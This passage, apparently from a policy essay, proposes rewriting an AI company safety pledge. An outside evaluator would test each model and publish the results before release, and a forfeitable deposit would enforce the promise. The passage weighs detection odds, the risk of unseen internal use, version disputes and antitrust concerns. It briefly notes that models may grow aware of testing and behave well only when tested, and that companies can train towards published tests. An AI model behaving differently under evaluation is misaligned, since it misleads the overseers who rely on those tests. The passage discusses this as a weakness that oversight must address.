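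*From 1 July 2027, the company will not release a new model, or a new version of an existing one, until an outside evaluator has run the agreed tests and published the results. If any result passes the danger mark, the company will hold the model back until the evaluator confirms that safeguards have brought it under the mark.*

| | Seoul text | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Risk, as the company assesses it | Whether the published results came before the release, and whether any passed the mark |
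| Date | None for this clause | Every release from 1 July 2027, with a public list of releases and test dates every six months |
| Checker | The company | An evaluator that a government institute picks and all signers pay for through a common fund |
| Consequence | None | The company loses a deposit worth 3% of its yearly revenue, under a contract that a court can enforce |

If a company promised that an evaluator would publish its findings by the day a model was released, anyone could check the promise by comparing two dates, without having to settle how dangerous the model was. For example, if the company released the model on 10 September and the evaluator published on 2 October, the company missed its deadline by 22 days.

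The deposit has to be larger than what a company would lose by pausing. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a three-month pause that cut sales by a tenth during those months would cost $500 million. If the company would forfeit a $600 million deposit when caught releasing early, it does better to wait as long as the chance of getting caught is above about 83%. For a public release, that chance is close to 100%.

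The most serious objection to this rewrite is that it covers only releases. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, including to build the next one, and this stage concerns many of the people who worry most about AI. The promise could easily be reworded to cover internal use, but outsiders would rarely see a breach. If the chance of detection were 30%, the expected penalty would be $180 million, far less than the cost of waiting. The promise would need evaluators working inside the company, with a right to stay there.

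A model could also pass a test without being safe. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass. Companies can also train models towards published tests. The evaluator could keep some tests secret and replace the rest every six months, but companies would then be pledging to meet standards they hadn't seen. Ball's concern about flexibility applies too, because a test chosen in 2027 could be useless by 2028.

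It can also be unclear what counts as a new version. Google and xAI have both argued over which of their models a safety rule covered. The rewrite tries to avoid such disputes by including every version, but companies update their models often, and the evaluators might not keep up. Lighter tests for small updates would bring the disputes back, since somebody would have to decide which updates are small.

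Finally, few companies would sign, because companies avoid promises they could easily fail to keep, and those that refuse could win customers from those that wait. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also raise antitrust problems. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases addressed a similar reluctance among governments by taking effect only once countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. AI developers could likewise start the duty to hold models back only once an agreed list of companies, including Chinese ones, had signed. The duty to let an outsider test each model and publish the results is much less of a burden, and a single company could take it on alone.
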